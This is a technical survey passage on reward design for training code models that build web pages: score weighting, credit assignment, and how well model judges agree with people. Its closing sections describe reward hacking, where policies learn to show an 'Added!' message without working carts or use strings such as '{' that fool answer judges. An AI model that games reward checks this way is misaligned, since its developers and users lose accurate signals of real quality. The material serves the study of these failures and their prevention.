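The programmatic part of WebGrader operates the browser and records what happens. A model decides which flows the request requires, and another model call decides whether the recorded evidence is good enough. If the first model is stricter than the customer about a detail such as repeated items, the test will fail a cart the customer would have accepted.

In InterWebCoder, models make nearly all of these decisions before training starts. They write the tasks and the scripts, and assign fault when the rules can't. During training, ordinary code computes the functional half of the reward. In *WebVibe*, ordinary code also writes the checks, although a language model still proposes the plan behind them.

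Deciding earlier removes random variation between pages but makes mistakes permanent. A wrong check does little harm if all 32 candidates for a task fail it, but if a few happen to pass, GRPO reinforces them every time the task is repeated.

Developers can test a fixed script before using it, which is a practical advantage over a model that judges each page as it comes. They can run the script on a working shop, the same shop with the cart disconnected, and another working shop with different labels. If it rejects either working shop or accepts the broken one, they can correct it before it influences the policy.

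## Combining the scores and assigning credit to code

A verifier often produces several scores for one page, such as an appearance grade and the share of tests that passed, but GRPO needs a single reward. Combining the scores means deciding how much a good layout should count relative to a working shopping cart. The reward also applies to the page as a whole, although one function may be responsible for what worked and another for what failed. Some training methods try to identify which parts of the code were responsible for each result.

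### Four pages under two formulas

The simplest combination is a weighted sum. In WebGrader, Chen and colleagues use

*R* = 0.7 · 5*I* + 0.3*A*

where *I* is the weighted share of interaction flows that passed, from 0 to 1, and *A* is the appearance grade, from 0 to 5. The factor of 5 puts both on the same scale.

WebGen-R1 checks that a site renders before adding up its scores. A site that passes gets its appearance grade, plus 0.1 for clean logs and 0.1 for reasoning in the required format.

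Suppose the policy writes four shop pages. A is attractive, but its buttons do nothing. B is plain but works. C looks as good as A and passes half of its interaction tests. D fails to build. A, B and C all have clean logs and the correct reasoning format.

| Page | Appearance | Interaction | WebGen-R1 reward | Advantage | WebGrader reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, attractive, dead buttons | 4.5 | 0 | 4.7 | +0.81 | 1.35 | −0.52 |
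| B, plain, works | 3.0 | 1 | 3.2 | +0.03 | 4.40 | +1.31 |
| C, attractive, half works | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.7 | +0.81 | 3.10 | +0.53 |
| D, fails to build | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.64 | 0 | −1.32 |

WebGen-R1's formula reinforces A as strongly as C, because nothing in it depends on what happens after a click. WebGrader's formula discourages A and reinforces B most.

B avoids a penalty under WebGen-R1's formula only because D lowers the average. If the group contained just A, B and C, their advantages would be +0.71, −1.41 and +0.71. So as the policy learns to build every page, this reward could start to discourage plain pages that work.

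WebGrader's formula still gives A 1.35 points for its appearance, because a high score in one part of a sum can make up for a low score in another. Wang and colleagues limit this by capping their weighted average at 20 points out of 100 for any page on which no meaningful main interaction works, however attractive it is. Multiplying appearance by interaction would be stricter, but A would then get the same zero as D, and the policy would get no credit for building a page at all.

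### Changing the weights

Jiang and colleagues trained WebGen-R1 with every combination of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 as the weights for clean logs and reasoning format. Setting both weights to 0.1 gave the best overall result. Larger weights for clean logs were generally associated with worse appearance and fewer valid renders, and tended to reduce functional success when the format weight was small.

The log term is the only part of the sum that depends on how the code runs, but giving it more weight would change little in the example, because A, B and C all have clean logs. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1.0 would move B's advantage only from +0.03 to +0.12, and A would still get +0.77. When logs do differ, a large weight may do harm. A working shop with one missing image would lose a full point, while a page with very little JavaScript has little that can fail. Jiang and colleagues explain more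 generally that too much weight on sparse yes-or-no signals can hurt visual quality. Their sweep didn't include a score for working interactions, so it isn't evidence against giving such a score a large weight.

Chen and colleagues did compare rewards that include one. Their training runs started from the same fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, used the same 600 requests and differed only in the reward. The first two columns below show results on WebGen-Bench. The third gives the pass rate of fixed browser tests on a separate set of 250 tasks.

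| Reward | Functional success | Appearance (1–5) | Browser tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 33.6% | 2.19 | 25.6% |
| GUI agent | 42.0% | 3.15 | 33.9% |
| GUI agent and appearance | 42.7% | 3.43 | 29.3% |
| Uncorrected script and appearance | 44.1% | 3.46 | 33.5% |
| WebGrader and appearance | 52.0% | 3.48 | 39.9% |

Adding an appearance grade to the GUI agent's score made the pages look better and hardly changed functional success, but the pass rate on the fixed tests fell by 4.5 points. Correcting the script's mistakes raised functional success by 7.9 points with almost no change in appearance. Every page from the last three policies rendered on WebGen-Bench, so differences in rendering can't explain that gain. An accurate interaction score may therefore matter more than the exact weights, although none of these runs tested a split other than 70/30 between the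 two scores.

### A bonus for richer code

Tsai, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *WebUIProof*, introduce a benchmark of 219 tasks with about 3,000 interaction tests, and train two models with a reward of their own:

*R* = 0.6*V* + 0.3*U* + 0.1*M* + *P*

*V* is a vision-language model's grade for a screenshot, from 0 to 1, and *U* is the share of a GUI agent's actions that succeed. *P* contains penalties, such as −0.2 for invalid output. *M* is a bonus for richer code, including a non-trivial component structure and the use of stored state or event handlers.

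The bonus is meant to discourage pages that look acceptable but do almost nothing. However, it rewards the presence of such code even when the code does nothing useful. Page A could earn it by giving each dead button a handler that changes a variable the page never displays. A policy could also add components that nobody asked for. The low weight limits this incentive, but without the bonus A would trail B by only 0.12 under this formula, scoring 0.54 to B's 0.66.

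The agent's score can miss faults too. Unlike in WebGrader, a model proposes the actions after looking at the finished page, so a missing cart goes untested. An action can also count as successful because the number of elements in the DOM changed, so a message reading "Added!" could be enough to pass.

Tsai and colleagues also trained with each score on its own. Training on the visual grade alone produced attractive pages that worked poorly, while training on the agent's score alone produced simple-looking pages that responded well. Moving weight from the visual grade to the agent's score raised the share of pages on which every proposed interaction succeeded from about 28 to 37 percent. The share of pages that built successfully also rose, from about 58 to 64 percent. They chose weights of 0.6 and 0.3 as a compromise.

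On the benchmark's general web tasks, the combined reward did better than a visual reward alone:

| Model and reward | Failed to build | Accuracy, all pages | Accuracy, pages that built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned only | 56.3% | 26.1% | 60% |
| with visual reward | 41.4% | 38.8% | 66% |
| with combined reward | 36.1% | 41.8% | 65% |
| MIMO-7B, fine-tuned only | 58.7% | 23.8% | 58% |
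| with visual reward | 51.4% | 27.1% | 56% |
| with combined reward | 40.2% | 33.4% | 56% |

The last column divides overall accuracy by the share of pages that built. By this measure, the pages that built worked no better under the combined reward than under the visual reward, which suggests that the combined reward's advantage came almost entirely from producing more pages that build. The extra pages may have been for harder requests, which could hide some improvement. On 3D simulations, where every page from Qwen2.5-14B built, the combined reward led by only 0.9 points.

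### A checklist for each task

Fixed weights treat every request alike, although a company's landing page has little behaviour to test and a booking calendar has a great deal. Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WebCoder*, make a separate checklist from each task's requirements and choose a suitable check for each item. Scripts test whatever they can test directly. If the task supplies a design to reproduce, the verifier compares the page with the reference image. A vision-language model, GLM-5V-Turbo, grades qualities that a script can't measure. The reward is

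*R* = *G* · Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ

where *v*ᵢ is the score for requirement *i*, from 0 to 1, and the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1. *G* is 1 if the project builds, has a working entry point and renders in a browser, and 0 otherwise. Scripted checks carry 60 percent of the weight and the model's grades 40 percent.

The score is still computed with a gate followed by a weighted sum, so the result depends on what the checklist contains. Suppose all the scripted checks for the shop test interaction, and the appearance grade makes up the other 40 percent of the score. Pages A, B and C get 0.36, 0.84 and 0.66, and A has an advantage of −0.33. If half of the scripted weight instead goes to content, such as product names and prices, which all three pages display correctly, A rises to 0.66 and C to 0.81, while B stays at 0.84. A's advantage is then +0.24, so training again reinforces page A, even though its buttons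 don't work.

Dou and colleagues used this reward to train a coding agent that edits a project's files, runs the application and inspects it in a browser. They started from Qwen3.8-27B and tested the trained agent on two benchmarks. In Vision2Web, the agent gets screenshots of a site with several pages and has to build a working version. Webdev-Bench, which they built, has 40 projects with four or five requirements each. The agent sees one requirement at a time and has to add it without breaking the earlier ones. At the end, another agent operates the application and grades 1,125 hidden items across all the projects. A requirement counts as met only if every item under it gets the top grade, so good appearance can't compensate for broken functionality.

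| Model | Webdev-Bench, requirements met | Vision2Web, average score | Vision2Web, sites that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.8% | 41.1 | 48.5% |
| WebCoder-27B | 72.8% | 62.4 | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.1% | 62.5 | 98.5% |

The large gain on Vision2Web, like the gain from Tsai and colleagues' reward, came largely from more sites running. A site that doesn't run scores zero, so dividing the average score by the share of sites that ran gives the average for running sites. That was roughly 85 before training and 78 after, so the typical running site didn't improve, though the sites that ran only after training were probably harder to build. Results on Webdev-Bench are better evidence that the applications themselves improved, because the original model already delivered 95 percent of the projects. Webdev-Bench is also the benchmark closest to the training method, since both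 use checklists.

Many of these recipes come from researchers at companies that develop large models. Four of WebCoder's authors were interns at Zhipu AI, Meta employees co-wrote *WebUIProof*, and WebGen-R1 and WebCatalyst have authors at Alibaba and Microsoft. The papers give the reward formulas and usually the weights, but these are for research models of 7 to 35 billion parameters, and the companies may train their main products with different rewards.

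### Tracing success to functions

GRPO normally gives every token of a page the same advantage. If a shop page with a working cart and a broken search scores above its group's average, the update reinforces the code for both. Training on other pages with a broken search should eventually correct this, but that takes many groups.

Wang and colleagues speed this up with Action-Trace Credit, which uses the browser's record of the code that ran:

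1. While the GUI agent clicks, moves the mouse or presses keys, the browser's debugger records the call stack. This is the chain of functions running at that moment, from the innermost function out to the one that started the chain.
2. The system keeps the stacks only for actions that the step judge considered successful.
3. It finds each function in the page's source and then the tokens that make it up. The innermost function has depth 0, its caller depth 1, and so on. If functions overlap or appear in several stacks, the smallest depth counts.
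4. Each token *k* gets a weight *w*ₖ, which adjusts the page's advantage *A*:

*w*ₖ = 1 + *β* · sgn(*A*) · *γ*^*d*ₖ

*A*ₖ = *A* · *w*ₖ / mean(*w*)

Here *d*ₖ is the token's depth, sgn(*A*) is the sign of the advantage (+1 or −1), *β* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.9. Tokens outside the recorded functions have a weight of 1. Dividing by the mean weight keeps the page's average advantage at *A*.

The recorded functions make up about 23 percent of a page's code. If they all had depth 0 and the page's advantage were +1, their tokens would get +1.35 and all other tokens +0.90. If the page's advantage were −1, they would get −0.56 and −1.13. The code for a working cart on an otherwise poor page would therefore get about half the penalty of the code around it.

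Failed actions don't lower any token's weight. A click may do nothing because the policy never wrote the necessary code, and missing code doesn't appear in a call stack.

With this method, the policy needed 1.84 times fewer steps to reach a comparable training reward. That figure concerns the reward itself, but accuracy on WebGen-Bench shows a similar effect. It reached 56 to 57 percent at about step 30, compared with about step 70 without the method. The final ablation has these results:

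| Training | WebGen-Bench accuracy | Game functionality | Game appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Action-Trace Credit | 56.8% | 58.2 | 82.3 |
| With Action-Trace Credit | 56.9% | 63.2 | 87.5 |

On ordinary websites, the policy learned faster but didn't end up better. The games improved in both respects. The gain in appearance is odd, because styles and HTML never appear in a call stack and so receive a smaller share of the credit on good pages. It may have occurred because JavaScript draws much of what a player sees in a canvas game. Wang and colleagues list only one random seed, so chance may account for part of the difference.

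The method relies on the step judge being right. If the judge accepts an "Added!" message as proof that the cart works, the function that prints the message gets extra credit. The method would also need adapting for larger projects. Wang and colleagues' policy writes one HTML file with its scripts inside, so the browser runs the same text that the policy wrote. In a React project, a build step rewrites the code before the browser runs it.

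### Credit over a long project

WebCoder's agent works on a project for so long that its history can outgrow the model's context window, the amount of text the model can process at once. The system then summarizes the history, and the agent continues. Dou and colleagues treat the work between two summaries as a segment and give each segment its own advantage. They don't assign credit to individual edits, because an edit's effect becomes visible only after the agent builds and opens the application.

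At each boundary *k*, the system estimates how much of every requirement is complete. For tasks with a checklist, the estimate *φ*ₖᵢ is the share of requirement *i*'s expected content on the page that the agent most recently fetched from its own application. The checklist weights combine these estimates into a progress score, Φₖ = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*φ*ₖᵢ. Each segment then gets a value based on the progress from that point on:

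*b*ₖ = Σⱼ≥ₖ *γ*^(*j*−*k*) · (*γ*Φⱼ₊₁ − Φⱼ)

with *γ* = 0.995 and nothing added for the last segment. The system subtracts the average *b*, weighted by segment length, and adds the remainder to the GRPO advantage of the whole attempt. Progress can therefore move credit between segments without changing the attempt's average.

Suppose a project has four equally long segments, and progress stands at 0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 as they begin. The agent broke something in the second segment and repaired it in the third. The adjustments are +0.44, −0.15, +0.05 and −0.34, so the repair gets more credit than the damage. But the last segment gets the least, even if the agent did useful work in it. This is because each segment gets some credit for later progress, which favours early work, and progress during the last segment counts only through the final reward.

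The progress score also measures content rather than behaviour. An online shop whose buttons do nothing displays the same products and labels as a working one, so making the buttons work wouldn't raise the score. Only the final verifier can reward working buttons, and only if the checklist tests them.

When Dou and colleagues dropped this rough measure and gave every segment the same advantage, the average score on Vision2Web fell from 62.4 to 52.6, and the share of sites that ran fell from 80.3 to 66.7 percent. Dividing each score by the share of sites that ran gives about 78 with segment credit and 79 without it. Segment credit therefore seems to have helped the agent finish more sites that run, but not to have made the running sites better. This is plausible because the progress score rises only when the agent opens its application and finds the expected content there.

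## How far the judges agree with people and with one another

Most of these rewards depend on a model to judge whether a page looks good or a feature works. Researchers usually check such a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. That check works only if people agree with one another, and they often disagree about web pages.

### How often people agree

*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) started from a public collection of 10,501 requests, each with two pages by different models and the vote of the user who had made the request. Two experts used both pages in 100 of these pairs and recorded which was better or whether they tied. The experts agreed with each other on 65.0 percent of the pairs and with the original users on 53.0 percent.

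Most of the disagreement was about ties. With ties left out, the experts agreed with each other 91.3 percent of the time and with the users 77.4 percent of the time. Two experts rarely prefer opposite pages, but they often disagree about whether a difference is big enough to matter. Such close cases have no single right answer, although people can still rank pages that are clearly unequal.

Li, Zheng and colleagues then wrote rubrics for 50 pairs. Each rubric is a tree of yes-or-no items about the page's purpose, visible elements and behaviour. Two annotators using these rubrics agreed on 92.0 percent of the pairs, ties included. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote rubrics of about 30 items each for the remaining pairs, and agreement on a sample was 89.7 percent.

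The improvement is too large to be chance, but it doesn't mean the request had a right answer all along. The annotators got new rules along with the rubrics. They generally had to count working features for more than looks, name a winner if they saw any important difference, and use the rubric to settle hard cases. People who follow the same rules will agree more often. If another team wrote rules that put looks first, its annotators might agree just as well on different winners. The annotators were two of the researchers, so strangers might apply the rubrics less uniformly. A rubric can still make a good reward, because training needs a consistent standard, but whoever writes the rubric partly sets that standard.

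### Judges on 654 pairs

The finished benchmark has 654 pairs, and the experts called 109 of them ties. A judge that always chose the second page would match the experts 42.2 percent of the time. Li, Zheng and colleagues tested judges with pairwise comparison, where the judge sees both pages together, and with single grading, where it scores each page separately and the page with the higher total wins. Models that accept images received the code and a screenshot.

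| Judge | Agreement, single grading | Agreement, pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.86% | 70.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.17% | 70.18% |
| GPT-4o | 57.65% | 67.74% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 50.00% | 66.36% |
| GUI-agent workflow | 60.55% | – |
| People | – | 84.56% |

GPT-4.1 was the best model judge in pairwise comparison, but its agreement was about 14 points below that of people. Excluding ties raises its agreement to 83.49 percent, so much of its difficulty is in recognizing ties.

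The single-grading column matters more for training, because most of the published rewards score one page at a time. GPT-4o, which supplied the grades for WebGen-R1, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the critic in ReLook, both do poorly in this column. This is partly because they give some unequal pages the same total, which counts as wrong. In GRPO an undeserved tie does less harm than a reversed order, because it gives the two pages equal advantages instead of favouring the worse one.

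Rubrics also helped the judges when they graded pages singly, but made little difference in pairwise comparison. On the pairs without ties, GPT-4o's agreement rose from 63.85 percent with five-point scales to 74.86 percent with yes-or-no rubric items, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's rose by 20 points. A reward that must grade pages separately should therefore use many narrow questions rather than a few broad grades.

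Judges did poorly from screenshots alone. GPT-4.1's pairwise agreement was 60.55 percent from images, 69.57 percent from code and 70.34 percent from both. GPT-4o, grading pages one at a time from images as it did for WebGen-R1, reached 53.36 percent. The benchmark's setup differed from WebGen-R1's in supplying only an initial screenshot and using different criteria. Still, the results support ReLook's decision to show its critic the code.

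The judges agreed with one another more than with the experts. In pairwise comparison, two models usually gave the same verdict on more than 75 percent of the pairs, and often on more than 80 percent, but no model matched the experts on more than 70.34 percent. This suggests that the models share some mistakes, which averaging several judges would not remove. In single grading, two models typically agreed on only 50 to 65 percent of the pairs, so the choice of judge can change which page gets the higher reward.

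The order of the pages also affects the verdict. When Li, Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 each pair in both orders and asked it only to name the winner, it chose the second page both times in 15.8 percent of pairs. DeepSeek-V3 chose the first page both times in 11.6 percent. A reward based on comparisons, such as RVPO, can cancel this preference by showing each pair in both orders, which takes twice as many judge calls.

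### Where the judges go wrong

Some errors come from reading a requirement too literally. In one example, the rubric asked for a row of stars to rate a "Demonstration", and the page had the same row under the label "Presentation". People accepted it, but a language model and a GUI agent both rejected it, even though the instructions allowed different wording. A test script makes the same kind of error when it rejects a working button because of its identifier, so using a model instead of a script doesn't necessarily prevent it.

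Other errors depend on what evidence the judge has. Li, Zheng and colleagues collected 502 specific tasks to study them, such as editing a question on a review page. People tried each task and found that 279 worked and 223 didn't. Two language models judged the tasks from the code alone, and the GUI agent UI-TARS-1.5 tried to carry them out.

Li, Zheng and colleagues report precision, the share of accepted features that really work, and recall, the share of working features that the judge accepts. GPT-4.1 had a precision of 72.1 percent and a recall of 90.0 percent. The agent had 82.4 and 70.3 percent. Together with the number of working and broken features, these figures also give the share of broken features that each judge accepted:

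| Judge | Working features accepted | Broken features accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, reading code | 90.0% | 44% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reading code | 93.5% | 51% | 73.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, operating the page | 70.3% | 19% | 75.1% |

GPT-4.1 and the agent are equally accurate but make opposite mistakes. A model that reads code can pass a broken cart because the code contains a function called `addToCart`, even if that function never runs. An agent is less likely to make this mistake, but it can navigate incorrectly or misread the screen and then mark a working feature as broken.

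Two judges can be equally accurate without being equally good as rewards. If a judge accepts code that merely looks relevant, the policy can earn reward by writing more of it. When an agent acts as the judge, its failures penalize good pages, but they don't reward the policy for leaving a feature broken.

In the whole-page comparison, errors in planning and running the tests cancelled any advantage the agent had. With the same rubrics, GPT-4.1 reached 65.0 percent agreement by reading the code, while the agent workflow reached 60.55 percent. Accepting an interactive feature if either GPT-4.1 or the agent accepted it raised agreement to 66.2 percent. That rule suits a benchmark better than a reward, because it accepts every dead button that GPT-4.1 accepts. Requiring both to accept would be safer in training, but it would reject more working features.

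### Judges of 2026

The models in *WebDevJudge* date from 2025 or earlier, and its agent was much weaker than current ones. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, tested newer models on 6,858 pairs of pages. Real users had spent one to ten minutes with the pages in each pair and then chosen a winner, and the researchers left out ties. Gemini 3 Flash predicted the user's choice 65.6 percent of the time from the code, 67.6 percent with a screenshot as well, and 69.1 percent with a record of an agent operating both pages. GPT-5.6 Luna did no better with screenshots or interaction records than with code alone. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on 20,160 earlier votes reached 68.2 percent without interaction records and 70.2 percent with them.

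These figures are lower than GPT-4.1's 83.49 percent on pairs without ties, but the two sets of scores are measured against different labels. *WebDevJudge* uses labels from experts with a rubric, while Chi and colleagues use one person's vote with no rubric. The experts in *WebDevJudge* matched such votes only 77.4 percent of the time with ties left out. If the newer votes are about as variable, a judge as good as those experts would also score about 77 percent, so 70 percent is closer to the practical limit than it appears.

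Judging specific requirements should depend less on taste. Chi and colleagues collected 412 requirements from users' conversations with models that were building games for them. An agent that inspected only the code judged 77.0 percent correctly, and one that could also draw on interaction judged 81.6 percent correctly. But 323 of the requirements were broken, so if these figures are plain accuracy, answering "broken" every time would have scored 78.4 percent, slightly better than the code-only agent. *JoyFrontBench* (2026) reports that an automated judge agreed with human labels on 83.47 percent of 726 pass-or-fail criteria. Whether that is much better than a fixed answer depends on how many of the criteria passed.

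Appearance may be even harder to judge. In *TASTE* (2026), five designers ranked sets of four graphic designs made for the same prompt, a task similar to judging a GRPO group. The best of nine automatic systems agreed with the designers' majority on 54.3 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The study did not test web pages, and spotting a visibly broken page is much easier than choosing between two competent designs. But as a policy improves, more of its comparisons are between competent designs.

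Judges seem to agree with people more when they score several qualities separately. In *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (2026), a judge that did this had 43.3 percent higher agreement with users than one that gave a single score from 1 to 10, tested on 200 pairs with a clear winner. Some of the gain probably came from breaking ties, which are common when a judge gives each page one whole number.

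### A correlation over 101 sites

To check the reward used in WebGen-R1, Jiang and colleagues had three experienced frontend developers rate the functionality and visual appeal of 101 generated sites, then compared the combined ratings with the reward. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the two follow a straight line, was 0.762. The Spearman correlation, which uses only rank order, was 0.734.

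That result is good evidence that the reward separates strong sites from weak ones. But because the ratings combine function and appearance, the result doesn't show how well the reward tracks either one. Scores from a judge that assessed only appearance could still correlate well with the combined ratings.

The figure also describes differences among sites built for many requests, whereas GRPO compares sites built for the same request. Suppose the reward equals the quality that people perceive plus a random error. If the standard deviations of quality and error are σ_q and σ_e, the correlation is

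*r* = σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

A correlation of 0.762 means that the variance of the error, σ_e², is about 0.72 times the variance of quality, σ_q². If the standard deviation of quality within a group is half that of the 101 sites, and the error variance is unchanged, the correlation within the group falls to 0.51.

Training adds a more serious problem, because it changes the pages. Suppose that on 60 of 100 ordinary shop pages the cart works and an "Added!" message appears, on 35 neither happens, and on 5 the message appears but the cart stays empty. A judge that checks only for the message is right about 95 pages, and its verdicts have a correlation of 0.90 with whether the cart works. If a policy is then trained until every page shows the message, the judge passes them all, whether 90 of the carts work or 10, so its verdicts no longer help distinguish working carts from broken ones. The correlation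 was high because ordinary developers and models usually add the message along with a working cart, but the reward requires only the message.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) distinguishes the faithfulness of a reward, which is how much of the user's intent it reflects, from its robustness, which is whether this still holds when a stronger policy optimizes against it. A correlation between a judge's scores and human ratings on a fixed set of pages measures only faithfulness. To test robustness, researchers would have to collect human ratings of pages from successive stages of training and see whether the correlation lasts.

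### The same model in training and testing

To reduce cost, Jiang and colleagues used one version of GPT-4o for every task that involved images. It graded screenshots for the reward and appearance in the final test, and it ran the GUI agent that tested functions. If GPT-4o scores large headings and colour gradients higher than people do, the policy learns to produce them and the test then counts them as an improvement. The functional results are less affected by this problem because the agent's verdicts were not part of the reward.

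Chen and colleagues kept the training and test judges more separate, but not completely. GPT-5.4-mini graded appearance during training, and the larger GPT-5.4 graded it in the test. Two models from one developer may well grade appearance similarly. The separation was clearer for functionality, where the training verifier used DeepSeek-v4-flash and the test used GPT-5.4.

Changing the evaluation set-up can change a benchmark result a great deal. Both teams tested o4-mini and Qwen3-8B, without further training, on the same 101 requests from WebGen-Bench:

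| Model and evaluation | Sites that rendered | Functional success | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, tested for WebGen-R1 | 56.5% | 27.3% | 3.31 |
| o4-mini, tested for WebGrader | 89.1% | 40.7% | 2.49 |
| Qwen3-8B, tested for WebGen-R1 | 12.5% | 3.7% | 2.57 |
| Qwen3-8B, tested for WebGrader | 90.1% | 14.9% | 1.51 |

In the WebGrader evaluation, both models built more working sites but received much lower grades for appearance. The judge can't be the only cause of these differences, since it doesn't decide whether a site renders. The instructions or the build process probably differed too. The functional success rates of the trained WebGen-R1 and WebGrader policies were measured differently, so the gap between them doesn't show how much better one reward is.

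### One model under several rewards

The training runs in which Chen and colleagues changed only the reward allow a fairer comparison, because every policy took the same two tests. One was WebGen-Bench. The other, WG-core-250, supplied the fixed browser tests and comes from a benchmark that other researchers built. It also includes a GPT-5.4 grade for visual quality. With the original Qwen3-8B included, the results are:

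| Training | Functional success (agent) | Browser tests passed | Appearance, WebGen-Bench (1–5) | Visual quality, WG-core-250 (0–20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 27.4% | 1.51 | 5.8 |
| Fine-tuning only | 33.6% | 25.6% | 2.19 | 5.5 |
| GUI-agent reward | 42.0% | 33.9% | 3.15 | 6.9 |
| GUI agent and appearance | 42.7% | 29.3% | 3.43 | 7.2 |
| Uncorrected script and appearance | 44.1% | 33.5% | 3.46 | 7.1 |
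| WebGrader and appearance | 52.0% | 39.9% | 3.48 | 8.2 |

WebGrader came first in both tests, which fits its better detection of planted faults. Its lead over the uncorrected script is spread across many tasks. Scored pass-or-fail on WG-core-250, the WebGrader policy passed 43 tasks that the script policy failed, and the reverse happened on 13.

The tests give conflicting results on two other steps. One is the appearance grade added to the GUI-agent reward, which improved the pages' looks but lowered the share of browser tests passed. The number of pages that rendered on WG-core-250 fell only from 212 to 205, too little to explain the drop. Someone who had run only the agent-based test would have concluded that the appearance grade did no harm. Wang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in WebCatalyst, where games worked better but looked worse.

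The agent's scores and the browser test results differ even more on the effect of fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, functional success as judged by the agent more than doubled, while the share of browser tests passed fell slightly. Differences between the tasks may explain this, because the fine-tuning examples were React projects like those in WebGen-Bench, whereas WG-core-250 also includes single interface components and data visualizations.

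Six outside models also took both tests. Across all twelve models, functional success correlates at 0.88 with the share of browser tests passed. Models that do well on one test generally do well on the other, but the two tests can still disagree about whether a particular change in the reward helped. Chen and colleagues also trained only one policy per reward. Their statistical tests account for the choice of tasks but not for random variation between training runs, so the drop in browser tests passed needs to be replicated before anyone treats it as a general effect of appearance rewards.

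### Two methods on a newer model

While evaluating InterWebCoder, Xiao, Dai and colleagues also tested existing rewards under harder conditions. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model than either method originally used, with the WebGen-R1 and WebGen-Agent methods. They then tested the results on IWR-Bench and Vision2Web, the same benchmarks they used for InterWebCoder.

| Model | IWR-Bench, function | IWR-Bench, appearance | Vision2Web, function | Vision2Web, appearance |
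|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 20.6 | 34.1 | 42.2 | 28.9 |
| with WebGen-R1 training | 16.7 | 22.3 | 35.3 | 14.1 |
| with WebGen-Agent training | 15.0 | 24.0 | 29.3 | 13.6 |

Both methods made the model worse on every measure. The overall score on IWR-Bench fell from 24.65 to 18.36 with WebGen-R1 training and to 17.7 with WebGen-Agent training. On Vision2Web, it fell from 35.56 to 24.70 and 21.47, respectively.

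These results come from a rival team with its own method to promote. Xiao, Dai and colleagues reasonably used the best settings from the original papers, but the original researchers had chosen those settings for other models, whereas InterWebCoder's were tuned on Qwen3.5-9B. This difference could explain some of the gap between InterWebCoder and its rivals. It is a weaker explanation for a fall below the untrained model, unless the old settings were actively harmful.

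The mismatch between tasks is a stronger objection. The judges in WebGen-R1 and WebGen-Agent reward any attractive design that fits a written request, whereas IWR-Bench and Vision2Web reward likeness to one specific design. A policy that has learned its own style of modern website could lose points for what its reward encouraged, which may be why the appearance score on Vision2Web fell by half. WebGen-Agent also trains a model to improve a site over many rounds of feedback, and Xiao, Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this training transfers poorly outside that loop.

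They attribute WebGen-R1's result to its reward, which doesn't check individual state changes. That would explain a small gain, but not a loss. Imitation may have contributed to the loss. Both methods, as published, first train the policy to copy sites or trajectories from older models, which helped a weak starting model but might hold back a stronger one. InterWebCoder's own imitation stage also lowered the overall scores slightly, to 22.62 and 34.82, before reinforcement learning raised them.

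The re-test is therefore good evidence that these two methods don't carry over to a new model and a different task, but weak evidence about how well their rewards work on open-ended requests. In controlled runs on such requests by Chen and colleagues, by contrast, a GUI-agent reward raised both functional success and the share of browser tests passed. A more balanced comparison would also train InterWebCoder and the competing methods on one base model and test them all on WebGen-Bench, which has no reference designs and is outside the task InterWebCoder was built for.

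## How training exploits the reward, and what limits it

Training can make a judge's rare mistake common. When the judge scores a page too highly, the update makes the policy more likely to write pages like it.

### How a rare error becomes common

Suppose that 1 percent of a policy's shop pages display "Added!" without adding anything, and the judge takes the message as proof of a working cart. Suppose also that each update raises the odds of writing such a page by 5 percent. If *p*₀ is the initial share of these pages and *p*ₙ the share after *n* updates, then

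*p*ₙ / (1 − *p*ₙ) = 1.05ⁿ · *p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)

The share is 10 percent after 50 updates, 57 percent after 100 and 94 percent after 150.

Real growth is less regular because in GRPO it depends on the other pages in the group. If one page out of eight gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, that page's advantage is +2.65. Once seven of the eight get 1, each of the seven has an advantage of only +0.38. GRPO therefore reinforces an exploit most strongly while it is still rare, especially on requests where the policy can't yet write a working page.

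Random errors don't build up in this way. If the judge's mistakes were equally likely to raise or lower the odds by 5 percent at each update, 100 updates would typically raise or lower them by a factor of about 1.6, and the share would stay near 1 percent. Noise mainly slows training. *CogEvol* trained a model to make slides from bare topic names, but the judge's scores were too noisy to learn from, and progress stalled until the model received detailed briefs.

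Systematic errors also tend to favour pages that are easy to write. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that superficial features that score well are easier to produce than real improvements, so training shifts probability toward them. For example, displaying "Added!" takes one line of code, but a working shopping cart has to keep track of items, quantities and totals.

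### Which errors a policy finds

A judge can have weaknesses that a policy never exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this on mathematics problems, with language models judging the answers. They predict the first exploit from a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = *N* · *p* · FPR

*N* is the number of responses in a training step, *p* is the share of them that contain a given pattern, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is how often the judge wrongly accepts that pattern. Even a pattern that the judge always wrongly accepts has almost no exposure if it rarely appears in the policy's responses.

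Lyu and colleagues mixed 14 patterns that fool judges into the policy's fine-tuning examples, such as an answer consisting only of "{" or the words "Thought process:". A pattern took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first to take hold was always the one with the highest exposure. Using the false-positive rate alone would have identified that pattern in only 6 of the 12. All 12 runs used hard problems, each of which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts.

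After one weakness is fixed, training can exploit another. In three of four further runs where a rule blocked one pattern, exposure correctly predicted which other pattern would spread first. But exposure measured before training doesn't predict what happens later in training. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often eventually replaced the one that had spread first.

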